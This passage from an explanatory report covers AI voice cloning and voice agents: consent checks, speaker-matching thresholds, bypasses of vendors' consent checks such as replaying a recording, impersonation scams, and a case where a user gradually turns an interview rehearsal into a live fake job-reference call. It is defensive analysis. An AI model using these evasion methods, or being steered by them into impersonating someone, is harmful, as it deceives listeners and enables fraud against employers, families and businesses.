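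Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) goes further by demonstrating a system in which a language model writes a new consent sentence for each session. The speaker reads it into a live microphone, and the system makes the clone from that recording. It therefore needs no separate sample, which could have been taken from a stranger's videos. Hugging Face concedes that the method is "not foolproof", because another speech system could generate the sentence. Random wording stops people from replaying old recordings but does little against a fast clone. A 10-second limit was a bigger obstacle when synthesis was slower.

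### How speaker matching works

To compare two recordings, software reduces each to a speaker embedding, the list of numbers described earlier, and computes their cosine similarity. The provider chooses a threshold and accepts the pair as a match if the similarity reaches it.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Daniel's sample gives (2, 1, 2) and his consent recording gives (2, 2, 1). Each list has a length of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so

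c = (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

With a threshold of 0.80, Daniel passes. His brother's recording gives (2, −1, 2), which scores 7/9, or about 0.78, and fails. A year later Daniel's speech has become slurred, and a new recording gives (3, 0, 0), which scores 6/9, or about 0.67, and also fails. The provider could lower the threshold to 0.65 so that Daniel passes again, but then his brother would pass too, because any threshold low enough for Daniel's new recording is also low enough for his brother's.

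A system makes a false rejection when it turns away the real speaker and a false acceptance when it passes somebody else. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 200 are trying to clone a voice that isn't theirs. If a threshold of 0.80 produces 5% false rejections and 1% false acceptances, the system turns away 490 honest people and passes 2 impostors. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 might change those rates to 1% and 4%, so the system would turn away 98 honest people and pass 8 impostors. An honest person can usually try again, while an impostor who succeeds can use someone else's voice for fraud, so a provider has reason to prefer the higher threshold.

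Retries make both impostors and honest speakers more likely to pass. If an impostor has a 1% chance of passing each of five independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An honest speaker with a 5% chance of rejection on each attempt would fail all five only about one time in three million. Real attempts aren't independent, though, since the same poor microphone or slurred speech can spoil every one. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises people who fail verification to match the sound and speaking style of their original recordings, which someone in Daniel's position may be unable to do.

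All these rates apply only to impostors who use their own voices. An impostor who plays a clone of the target should score much higher, because developers build clones to match the original voice. In the forensic test by Malinka and colleagues, some commercial clones scored within the range of genuine recordings. A provider therefore also needs a test for synthetic speech, which will make errors too.

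### What Consumer Reports found

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six cheap or free voice-cloning products. They came from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify (Consumer Reports, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). The organisation's technology policy director described the method to a Senate subcommittee that May (Brookman (2025), *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*). Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as any stranger could, and easily succeeded with four of the six products.

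ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI required some live speech, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's required statement was harder to fake, though a clone from another service could have spoken it.

Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the industry lacks safeguards. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that some of the findings rest on companies' own statements and that not all of the companies replied. The cloning attempts are better evidence because the researchers saw for themselves whether they got a clone.

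Consumer Reports recommended that companies have speakers read a unique script, collect payment card details so that investigators can trace misuse, and block phrases common in scams. Speechify has since adopted the first measure for developers, after an unsuccessful attempt in its own apps. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleged that Speechify asked people to read a script but accepted whatever they said. Users could also skip the reading by uploading a file. The group says its testers cloned Joe Biden's voice and used it to repeat the message from the 2024 robocall. These are one side's allegations, and no regulator has ruled on them.

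On September 23, 2026, Speechify switched off the old consent form in its developer interface, which had required only a name and an email address. Speakers now read a single-use phrase that soon expires, and the software checks both the words and the voice. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* calls unchecked cloning "a safety liability" and gives that as the reason developers got less than the usual 12 months to adapt. But clones made under the old rules still work, and the change applies to the developer interface, while the complaint was about the company's apps.

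ElevenLabs says it requires a voice check for professional clones, for which it recommends at least 30 minutes of audio. It also makes instant clones from a minute or two of audio, which a scammer is much more likely to have.

### People who can't pass a spoken test

The strongest of these checks exclude the people with the best reason to want a clone. Runway's *Voice verification* requires reading a short script aloud, which Ezekiel could not have done, and Daniel's voice may no longer match his sample.

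Someone with a recent diagnosis can avoid the problem by recording a consent statement along with the samples, while the two still match. For people who have already lost their speech, the provider needs staff to review other evidence. They can check the applicant's identity, ask where the old recording came from, and question the applicant through the device they normally use to communicate. A determined fraudster would find it easier to fool a reviewer with a sad story than to beat a good automated check, so the provider could initially limit such a clone to reading typed text. This limit gives Ezekiel most of what she wanted while giving a fraudster less than a fully conversational agent would.

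### What the consent has to cover

The sentences that OpenAI and Google require give consent to the creation of a synthetic voice model. They don't mention phone calls, or anything else the voice might do. Deepslate, which sells voice agents, advises its customers to get written permission that specifies uses such as automated inbound or outbound calling. For Daniel, a permission that an agent could follow might include:

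- **Purpose.** The clone may read his messages aloud. Conducting calls for him requires separate permission.
- **Listeners.** It may talk to his family, his doctor and his pharmacy, but not to his pupils' parents.
- **Duration.** The permission lasts for six months, and then the provider asks him again.
- **Topics.** On calls that it conducts itself, the agent may discuss times and deliveries. It may not offer opinions or describe his health.
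- **Withdrawal.** He can stop the clone with one movement that he will still be able to make as the disease progresses.

Withdrawal is the hardest of these to enforce. If someone revokes a voice on OpenAI's system, a developer who tries to use it gets an error. Google's system gives the customer a text string that represents the voice, and the customer stores it and can use it on several devices at once. Unless Google blocks the string, Daniel would have to trust everybody who holds a copy to delete it. Withdrawal also can't recall audio people have already heard or saved. Under EU data protection law, where a company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, so a company that lets someone authorise a clone in 10 seconds couldn't require a month of emails to remove it.

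### When someone else holds the clone or gives the consent

Suppose a company clones a sales manager's voice for training videos and later wants an agent to phone customers with it. Her recorded consent statement proves that she agreed to something, but she may have feared for her job if she refused, and she probably wasn't thinking of sales calls. The provider should require her agreement to the new use and disable the clone when she leaves the company, unless she has signed a separate contract. ElevenLabs has a good arrangement for this. According to its *Professional Voice Cloning*, customers can't make a professional clone of another person, even with consent. That person has to create it in their own account and share it through a link, so the clone would be in the manager's account rather than her employer's.

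The law gives her uneven protection. Since January 2025, California's AB 2602 statute has made some vague contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable when the worker had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law firm CMS points out that Britain has no general right to own one's voice, so a British employee would have to rely on her contract, data protection law and a few other rules that legislators wrote for different purposes.

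Children's voices need a stricter default. OpenAI bans them when developers create voices from descriptions, and a general-purpose agent has little reason to clone a child's voice. But a 12-year-old who is losing her speech has the same reason as Daniel to want a clone. A provider could make an exception for assistive use if both the parent and the child agree, and limit the clone to words that the child chooses. The parent shouldn't be able to use it for anything else. She may want an older-sounding voice as she grows up, and control should pass to her when she becomes an adult.

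Daniel's permission to read out his messages no longer applies if he dies, because he won't be writing any. His widow may inherit legal rights in his voice, but she can't supply his opinions. If he recorded a clear wish for the clone to read bedtime stories to his children, the agent can follow it. For new conversations in his voice, the provider should require both specific permission he gave while alive and his heirs' agreement. The heirs' permission alone might make the clone lawful in some places, but the agent would still be making up what Daniel says to his children.

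While Daniel is alive, his wife may manage his account and tell the agent that he agrees. Even if she is honest, her word is only a user's statement, the weakest signal in the table. A power of attorney might let her deal with his bank, but she can do that without his voice, either in her own name or through an agent that says who it is calling for.

Honest carers can also be wrong about what someone wants. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Controlled tests in the 1990s found that the helpers were writing the messages, usually without realising it. An agent that builds fluent sentences from a few faint signals could make the same mistake, and Daniel's own voice would make the result more convincing. The provider should therefore put the question to him through his own device, preferably when his wife isn't helping him answer, and give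 him an easy way to veto what the agent is about to say.

### What Daniel's sister believes

Suppose Daniel has passed every check and agreed to let the agent make calls in his voice. The agent phones his sister Ruth to arrange a visit. She asks how he feels about his operation, and it says, "A bit nervous, but I'm glad you'll be there." Ruth will remember this as something her brother told her, though he never said it, and she may cancel a trip because of it. Even though Daniel consented, the agent has impersonated him, because Ruth believes he is the one answering her.

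The agent should introduce itself as an AI, as it would on any call, but the introduction is less effective when the agent uses a cloned voice. With a stock voice, Ruth can hear throughout the call that she isn't talking to her brother, Daniel. If the agent sounds like him, she may soon stop thinking about what it said at the start.

A provider could reserve the clone for words that Daniel has written or approved, and use a stock voice for anything the agent says without his approval. Ruth could then tell who was answering at any point in the call. Daniel may dislike this, since he wanted to get away from a generic voice. If he and Ruth can tolerate the pauses, he can avoid the stock voice by approving each reply before the agent speaks it. Ruth could also agree beforehand to let the agent arrange visits in his voice. A pharmacist who doesn't know about the arrangement hasn't agreed to it,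 so the agent should use the stock voice on that call.

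## Case: posing as a former manager for a job reference

Suppose Leo tells his voice agent, "A recruiter will ring this number; answer as my old manager, Dana Ruiz, and say I led the team." The agent should refuse to take the call as Dana. Daniel's sister could ask him later whether he really was nervous, but a recruiter who phones for a reference usually has only one short conversation with a stranger. The recruiter doesn't know how Dana should sound, so any confident adult voice would fool them, even if it wasn't a clone of hers.

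The lie harms the employer, who may hire Leo for work he can't do. It harms rival applicants, because someone who really has led a team could lose the job and never learn why. It also harms Dana, because if Leo does the job badly, the recruiter will remember her as the manager who vouched for him.

People already do this without AI. In 2017 Veronica Theriault applied to be chief information officer of a South Australian government department, at a salary of A$270,000. When the department checked her references, she posed as a previous employer and "gave glowing feedback" on herself, according to 6abc. She held the job for about a month and earned about A$33,000. She pleaded guilty to charges that also covered her false CV, and the court sentenced her to 25 months in jail, with at least 12 to serve. Collie Mail's *SA govt staffer jailed over dodgy resume* quotes the judge as saying the job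 might have given her access to sensitive material.

### Five versions of the request

| Version | Who hears the agent? | What does the listener believe? | What should the agent do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo rehearses alone | Leo | That the agent is playing a part | Play Dana |
| Dana has an agent deliver her own reference | The recruiter | That an AI is speaking for Dana | Agree, and stay within what she has approved |
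| Dana lets Leo's agent pose as her | The recruiter | That Dana is speaking | Decline, and help Dana give the reference herself |
| Dana knows nothing about it | The recruiter | That Dana is speaking | Decline, and help Leo find another referee |
| Leo invents a manager | The recruiter | That a real manager is speaking | Decline, and help Leo find a real referee |

When Leo rehearses alone, he can play the recruiter while the agent, speaking as Dana, calls him the best team leader she ever had. He can also practise asking her for a reference, which is probably more useful. But if he says his cousin will take the recruiter's call pretending to be Dana and needs to get her answers right, the agent should stop, because it would be helping to prepare a fraud even though only Leo can hear it.

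### A reference from the real manager

Dana may want her agent to take the call because she is travelling or finds speaking difficult. The agent can say, "I'm an AI assistant speaking for Dana Ruiz. She's written a reference for Leo and asked me to go through it with you." This is delegation with disclosure, as when Maria's agent phoned the restaurant, but a recruiter wants Dana's judgement, which is harder to delegate than a change of booking. If the recruiter asks whether Dana would hire Leo again and Dana hasn't said, the agent shouldn't guess from her notes.

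The agent also has to be careful how it declines to answer, because recruiters read a lot into evasions. A manager at a screening firm said in the business magazine CFO that a former boss who sticks to the bare facts "probably doesn't have anything good to say". In *Frank B. Hall & Co., Inc. v. Buck* (1984), a prospective employer had asked why an insurance firm fired Larry Buck, a salesman. His former office manager said that Buck hadn't reached his production goals, then added, "I can't go into it." The caller took this as a hint of something worse and didn't make an offer, and a Texas appeals court upheld the jury's finding of slander. So Dana's agent should say, "She didn't tell me, but I can ask her," which makes it clear that she isn't hiding anything.

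OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment without human review. A reference can decide whether Leo gets a job, so Dana should approve its content before the call. Leo can't make a false reference acceptable by reviewing the script himself, because the ban on deceit still applies.

Dana may also need her company's permission. Acas' *When an employer must give a reference*, a British guide to workplace rules, says an employer's policy can restrict what a reference includes and who may give it. The agent should find out whether Dana is speaking for the company or only for herself, and tell the recruiter which.

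### A manager who agrees to the pretence

Suppose Dana likes Leo but hates the phone, and tells him, "Just have your agent say it's me." Her consent deals with any complaint she might have, but the recruiter still believes a former manager is answering from memory, when the applicant's software is making up the answers. Employers check references to hear from someone other than the applicant, so the call would mislead the recruiter even if Leo really had led the team.

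Managers often sign reference letters that the applicant drafted, but they can read and correct a letter first, and signing it makes them responsible for what it says. On a live call, the recruiter might ask how Leo handled a missed deadline, and the agent would have to invent an answer that Dana had never seen. The agent can offer to draft a letter for Dana, or prepare notes so that she can do the call herself in five minutes.

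Dana may be taking a bigger legal risk than she realises. Most US states protect employers who give references in good faith, but *The Forgotten Role of Consent in Defamation and Employment Reference Cases* (Long, 2015) explains that an employer typically loses this protection by knowingly giving false information. An employer can also be liable for recommending a worker it knows is violent if that worker then hurts someone in the next job.

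### A manager who doesn't know, or doesn't exist

In Leo's original request, Dana doesn't know about the plan. He may have a sympathetic reason for leaving her out, such as an old grudge or a company that won't give references. Such refusals are common. Long cites a 2004 survey in which 53% of human resources professionals refused to give any information about former employees, and says this silence can hurt good workers. If Leo did lead the team, he deserves a way to show it, and the agent can help him approach a colleague or client who saw him do it. It can also help him tell the recruiter that he and Dana didn't get on, and offer the names of other former bosses, as a recruiter advises in the CFO article.

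Leo could instead have the agent answer as Karen Holt of Northfield Logistics, an invented manager at an invented company. This may not count as impersonation, since Holt isn't a real person, and rules on voice clones and likenesses don't apply either. But it harms the employer and the other applicants just as much as posing as Dana would. It is also safer for Leo, because the recruiter can't track down a real manager and ask. A model that has learned to refuse only when it recognises a real person's name will refuse to pose as Dana but agree to pose as Holt, even though that lie is harder to catch.

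### References for sale

Some British businesses sell references from invented managers at invented employers. Recruiter's *Rosser warns of hiring fraud due to rise in ‘Reference houses’* (2024) describes firms that supply jobseekers with fake employment, education, bank and identity references. Keith Rosser, a specialist in screening job applicants, warned members of parliament about them that January. The minutes of a parliamentary group, APPG MODE (2024), mention dozens of such firms posing as genuine businesses, while HRreview reports that over 100 came to light in 2023. Some set up websites and use contact details that resemble a legitimate company's.

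The buyers can become victims too. HR Magazine's *False references*, by a manager at the British fraud-prevention body Cifas, warns that sellers have later threatened to expose their customers unless they hand over confidential data from their new employer.

It is much harder to say how common fake references are. Irwin Mitchell's *One in five UK SMEs duped by a job candidate* describes a 2014 poll of owners and senior managers at small and medium-sized British firms. In the previous five years, 56% had heard from one to five fraudulent candidates, and a tenth had received more than ten fake references. Respondents could only report the fakes they had noticed. StrategyBrain's *Recruitment Online for Recruiters* (2026) cites a CareerBuilder study in which 29% of employers said they had caught fake references, but it gives neither the study's date nor its sample size, so the figure is weak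 evidence.

Britain once had an offence that closely fitted Leo's plan. The *Servants’ Characters Act 1792* (2008) applied to anyone who falsely posed as a servant's master or mistress, or as their relative, housekeeper or agent, and gave the servant a false "character", the old word for a reference. Parliament repealed it in 2008, after the Fraud Act 2006 had made it a crime in England and Wales to make a false statement dishonestly to gain money, even if the lie fails. That offence doesn't depend on whose name the liar uses, so it could cover Karen Holt as well as Dana.

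A 1909 Washington State law, *Obtaining employment by false letter or certificate*, makes it a misdemeanor to get a job using a false or forged letter or certificate of recommendation. Nevada has a similar law, *Obtaining employment by false or forged letter of recommendation or union card*. Neither law mentions phone calls, so a prosecutor might need a more general fraud law to charge Leo.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an AI voice posing as a referee. Reports on AI and hiring fraud mostly cover applicants. UTV.ie's *Rewriting the Rules of Trust in Hiring* (2026), for example, describes fake candidate profiles and simulated people in video interviews. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since employers rarely see a referee's face or speak to them twice.

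### When an AI checks the reference

Employers have started to automate their side of the call. *Scaling Reference Checks with AI* (Keel, 2026), a customer story from the software company Phenom, describes Joey, a voice agent at the childcare company Bright Horizons. The company needs two to four references for each caregiver, and its usual screening firm fails to complete about 15% of the checks. Joey was built to take over some of that work. Each referee first gets an email saying they will speak to a virtual agent and the call is recorded. Joey asks a set list of questions, follows up on worrying answers and flags them for a recruiter. The system had only just gone live, but Bright Horizons expected it to halve the time its staff spent chasing references. Enginehire's *Set Up and Use AI Reference Checker* and Emptor's *Sol Reference Check* describe similar products.

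Leo's agent should refuse to answer Joey's call as Dana, just as it would if the caller were human. A recruiter would read Joey's summary and rely on it, even though no human would hear the lie itself. If the job were in childcare, the people at risk would include children too young to report a bad carer.

### Posing as an employer to test a former boss

Leo may suspect that Dana is the reason he keeps losing job offers. He asks the agent to call her, pose as a prospective employer and find out what she says about him. Dana is now the listener, and Leo wants to deceive her to learn whether she is treating him unfairly.

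Human callers have sold this service for decades. The CFO article, from the early 2000s, describes Allison & Taylor, a firm that charged jobseekers $69 to $99. Its callers said only that they were doing "an employment verification and reference check", and never said who the client was. The former boss usually assumed the call came from a prospective employer. The firm said about half of the references it checked for jobseekers were mediocre to negative, though people who expect praise have less reason to pay for a check.

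According to HR Daily Advisor, another firm, Documented Reference Check, went further and used shell companies that looked like employers, with their own letterhead and phone numbers. Stenographers took down the conversations, which avoided state laws against secret recording, and the client got a sworn transcript for $79. The owner wouldn't confirm exactly how the firm worked.

American courts disagree about whether a jobseeker can sue over what a former employer says on such a call. After losing his job, Larry Buck hired an investigator, who told three people at his old firm that Buck was being considered for "a position of trust and responsibility". One called him a "classical sociopath". The firm argued that the investigator had tricked its staff, but the Texas court held that someone who deliberately defames another person is liable even if they are mistaken about who is listening. It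 upheld a judgment of $1,905,000, but this included damages for breach of contract, and the case also involved remarks to a genuine employer. Long shows that many other courts have rejected such claims, reasoning that workers invite the answer when they send someone to ask.

Long thinks those courts go too far. He would bar the claim if the worker already knew with reasonable certainty what the boss would say, or set up the call to manufacture a lawsuit. In other cases, he compares the caller to a housing tester, who poses as a tenant to find out whether a landlord discriminates. American courts have generally accepted that practice because such discrimination is hard to uncover openly.

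That is a good argument for letting a specialist service make these calls after checking the client's identity, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose voice agent, which has only the user's word that he is Leo. Texas Workforce Commission's *Job References and Background Checks* warns employers that a stranger asking about a former worker could be the worker's investigator, a debt collector, a stalker or an identity thief. Cheap automated calls would also give employers another reason to stay silent. HR Daily Advisor already tells them to protect themselves by confirming only job titles and dates.

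The agent should therefore decline to pose as an employer. It shouldn't borrow Allison & Taylor's wording either, because "I'm doing a reference check" would mislead Dana much as "I'm calling about Maria's reservation" would mislead a clerk who had asked for Maria. It can call Dana, say it is calling for Leo, and ask what she would tell an employer, though she may be more polite to it than to a recruiter. If a background-check company has screened Leo, the agent can help him request a copy of the report. If he has good evidence that Dana is lying about him, he may need a lawyer.

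### When practice turns into a real call

Leo may never make his original request in one sentence. He could start by asking for interview practice, with the agent as the recruiter. After ten minutes, he suggests swapping roles so that the agent plays a former manager. He gives the manager Dana's name, then her job title, then the dates they worked together. He corrects the agent when it says he "helped with" the team instead of "led" it. He then tells it to stay in character whatever happens and avoid mentioning AI. Then someone new comes on the line, thanks the agent for making the time, and asks if this is Dana Ruiz.

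Most of these steps would be normal in an innocent rehearsal, so the agent has to consider them together. In real interview practice, Leo would do most of the talking, because he needs to improve. Here he has spent several minutes perfecting someone else's answers. The instruction to be ready at three o'clock is another warning sign, since a rehearsal can usually start at any time.

Once the new voice appears, the agent has better evidence. The speaker may introduce herself by name and company, ask permission to take notes, or ask for dates that Leo supplied five minutes earlier. Leo, who had been interrupting constantly, may go quiet. The agent may also hear ringing or the thinner sound of a phone line. The clearest sign is a call from an outside number, which the calling software can detect without interpreting the conversation.

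In a transcript, the recruiter's question can look like Leo's next line, so the developer should label changes of speaker and tell the model when an outside call connects.

A friend might be playing the recruiter from another house, so even an outside call doesn't prove that Leo is cheating. The agent can step out of character and say, "I'm an AI playing Dana Ruiz. Is this a practice call?" This delays a practice call by only a few seconds. A real recruiter will have heard that she isn't talking to Dana, even if Leo jumps in and says yes. Leo's earlier instruction to stay in character doesn't prevent this, because he could agree to the pretence for himself but not for the recruiter.

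By the time the agent realises that the caller is a real recruiter, it may already have said "Dana speaking" and praised Leo's leadership. If it just hung up, she would still think she had a genuine reference. Before it ends the call, the agent should tell her that it is an AI, that it isn't Dana, and that its answers came from a practice script. Leo probably won't get the job if he meant to deceive her, but the disclosure gives him a chance to explain if she happened to ring during an honest rehearsal.

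## Case: scam calls in the voice of a relative, an executive or an official

A user asks a voice agent to phone an 81-year-old woman as her grandson, say that he is in jail and needs $3,000 for bail, and beg her not to tell his parents. The agent should refuse. A clone of the grandson's voice would make the call more convincing, but she could lose the money even if the agent used a stock voice. The agent should refuse even if the grandson consents, because the money is hers.

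Researchers at the University of Illinois showed in 2024 that voice agents can carry out common phone scams from start to finish. But a fraudster can hide the scam from an agent by leaving out the reason for a call or by giving the agent only one harmless-looking part of the plan.

### A daughter in tears

On May 14, 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. The number had her area code, according to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). She told a Senate committee in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026) that a man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, and that she then heard her daughter crying and apologising. The man said he worked for a drug cartel and wanted $20,000.

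The caller kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours. He told her to keep her phone charged and not to talk in the shops where she made the payments, and he listened while she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico in four transfers. About four hours in, she heard the voice again, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you." Finally he sent the couple to collect their daughter at a Walmart. She wasn't there, so Del Mastro phoned her and learned she was at work.

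Nobody has publicly shown that AI produced the voice. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes the use of AI as "suspected", and the police were still investigating. The voice sobbed only a few sentences, which a human accomplice might have managed. If an agent did produce them, it may have been asked for a frightened woman apologising to her mother, a request a filmmaker could equally have made.

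### A chief executive and his lawyer

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone then phoned in the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm and confirmed the request. Molesini had his finance department send the money, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The theft totalled €95 million, of which about €36 million was still missing in September, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

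That account comes from two unnamed sources. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, and Milan prosecutors were investigating one suspect. If the sources are right, the cloned voice was the lawyer's, and the chief executive appeared only in text. An agent making the lawyer's call would only have needed to confirm that a deal was real, not to ask for money or know about the WhatsApp message.

American prosecutors describe a very similar method in an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, made public on November 5, 2026. They allege that the men used AI to imitate chief executives on calls, told employees about a confidential transaction, and referred them to outside lawyers whom the group also impersonated. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), companies lost more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The alleged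 victims include two hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a pet food company.

None of this has gone to trial. Police arrested the three men in Spain and Britain, and the United States was still seeking their extradition in November. The Justice Department's announcement refers to "super intelligence" but names no tools, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out, so it isn't possible to tell whether a refusal by any particular AI company would have stopped the men.

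The second voice made both schemes clever, because companies teach employees to check a strange request with someone else, and the fraudsters provided that person.

### A minister and a secretary of state

In early 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and phoned some of the country's richest business people. They said they needed money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million to an overseas account, though Reuters says the money was later recovered.

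In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April, people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages to current and former officials and their contacts. The impostors wanted access to personal accounts rather than money. After building some rapport, they sent a link, supposedly for moving to another messaging app, that let them into the target's accounts. They could then use the contacts they found there to approach more people.

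That July the State Department warned its staff that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails on the messaging app Signal for at least two of them. Officials told reporters the attempts had failed. A filter that looked only for requests for payment would have missed these messages, because asking someone to continue a chat on Signal is an ordinary request that doesn't mention money.

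### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November and falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs' software.

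The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle. But when New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. A federal judge later ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters who had sued him alongside the League of Women Voters. Kramer said he had meant to warn the public about AI. His defence argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't sanctioned it.

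The verdict shows how hard it can be to apply a criminal statute to such a call, even when the caller admits arranging it. The fine was easier to justify because it depended on the false phone number, and the FCC didn't have to prove what any voter believed.

### How much money AI voices take

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in total losses reported in complaints about internet crime. Complaints involving AI accounted for $893 million of that, or about 4%. This was the first year the FBI counted them separately.

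PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, which could also mean a chatbot or a fake video, so the figure doesn't measure voice cloning. Of that total, investment fraud made up $632 million. Business email compromise, which includes fake instructions from executives, came to about $30 million, and family distress scams to just over $5 million. Government impersonators took $798 million overall, with or without AI.

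These figures omit victims who never realised they had heard a clone, and may include some who blamed AI but had heard a human actor. The American indictment suggests that the undercount is large. Prosecutors attribute to one group, over about 20 months, more than four times what the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in all of 2025, although some of the alleged victims were outside the United States.

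The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. It sorts these losses by whom the impostor claimed to be, not by how they produced the voice, so the total doesn't show how much involved AI voices. AARP, which represents older Americans, cites an FTC figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025, which doesn't separate out AI voices either.

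Surveys count some victims who never file a report. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a Gallup survey that estimated that Americans lost roughly $68 billion to scams in 2025 and found that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. The survey found no difference in victimisation by age. Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) estimates that true losses are 7 to 25 times the reported total. The low end of that range is about $147 billion, more than twice Gallup's estimate. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can give a reliable figure for the share that involves cloned voices.

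### The same warning signs in a real emergency

In November 2026, the FTC published an alert about scammers who pose as grandchildren. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the callers claim to need money for bail or car repairs, demand secrecy, and want to be paid quickly by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. An agent could notice most of these signs in a user's instructions, but honest people in trouble ask for similar things.

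Suppose a thief takes Elena's wallet in Lisbon the night before she flies home. She still has her phone, and while she talks to the police she asks her agent to call her grandfather. She needs €400 for the hotel by midnight and the login for the family's travel insurance, which he keeps. She would also rather not have her mother, who is recovering from heart surgery, hear about it tonight.

| Cue | Why a scammer wants it | Why Elena wants it | What the agent can do |
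|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | It leaves no time to check | The hotel wants its money by midnight | Give the deadline, but suggest checking first |
| Secrecy | It keeps away anyone who might spot the fraud | Her mother is ill | Pass on the reason, without telling him to keep it from everyone |
| Payment | The money is hard to recover | She has no cards | Leave him to arrange it with Elena or the hotel |
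| Credentials | They open an account | She has to file a claim | Ask him to give the login to Elena himself |
| A listener who doesn't know | He can't tell that the caller is a fake | He hasn't heard about the theft | Say that it is an AI and who it is calling for |

All five cues are present, but Elena is telling the truth, so an agent that refused whenever it counted three would wrongly turn her away. Advice given on Good Morning America was to treat anything that raises anxiety and demands immediate payment as a scam. That rule works for her grandfather because he can call her back in a minute, but if the agent followed it, Elena might be left without a bed.

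A fraudulent request can also show hardly any signs of fraud. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who got a call in his wife's voice asking for a credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. The request would have seemed normal to most couples, though nobody confirmed that the caller used AI.

The agent can learn more from how the user reacts to an honest version of the call. It could offer to say, "I'm an AI assistant calling for Elena. She's safe, but someone has stolen her wallet. Please ring her on her usual number before you send anything." If the user is Elena, this delays her by a few minutes, but it would defeat a fraudster because her grandfather would reach the real Elena. The agent should therefore insist on both the disclosure and the chance to check, and decline the call if the user forbids either.

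Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because a stranger can tell the agent that he is Elena. The agent would then pass on his lie in a polite, honest-sounding voice, which her grandfather might trust more than a stranger's. So the agent shouldn't read out an account number for the money.

### What each defence can stop

The model can refuse to place the call, which fully protects the listener from it. It can also intervene during a call, for example by stopping an old woman who starts reading out gift card numbers, telling her that it is an AI, and advising her to phone her family. But a model can judge a call only from the information it has, and the lawyer's call to Molesini might have looked like ordinary business. Once someone downloads a recording from a synthesis service, the model cannot control how it is used.

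Limits on accounts and numbers don't depend on the model's judgment. The Tasks version of Gemini can call only verified businesses, so it can't call a user's grandmother at home, whatever the user says. The same limit would also rule out Elena's call. A cap on the number of calls would have prevented a mass robocall, but it wouldn't stop a fraud that needs only one call to a bank chairman. Checking customers' identities deters some people and gives the police a lead, though criminals also use stolen accounts.

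Caller authentication deals with a different lie, the false number. American phone companies sign the caller ID on many calls under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts gives it one of three ratings:

- **A** means that the company knows the customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
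- **C** means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

An accurate A rating makes it harder for a stranger to display a bank's number, but it doesn't identify the speaker. A scammer who rents a Martinez number legitimately can get an A. Phone companies can also assign the wrong rating. Lingo gave the Biden calls its highest rating even though the caller had no right to use the number displayed. The system doesn't cover calls or voice messages sent through WhatsApp or Signal.

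Audio watermarks can help to trace a recording afterwards. A simple scheme shows how they work. The generator adds a faint secret pattern to the speech, so that each sample of the audio becomes

yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ,

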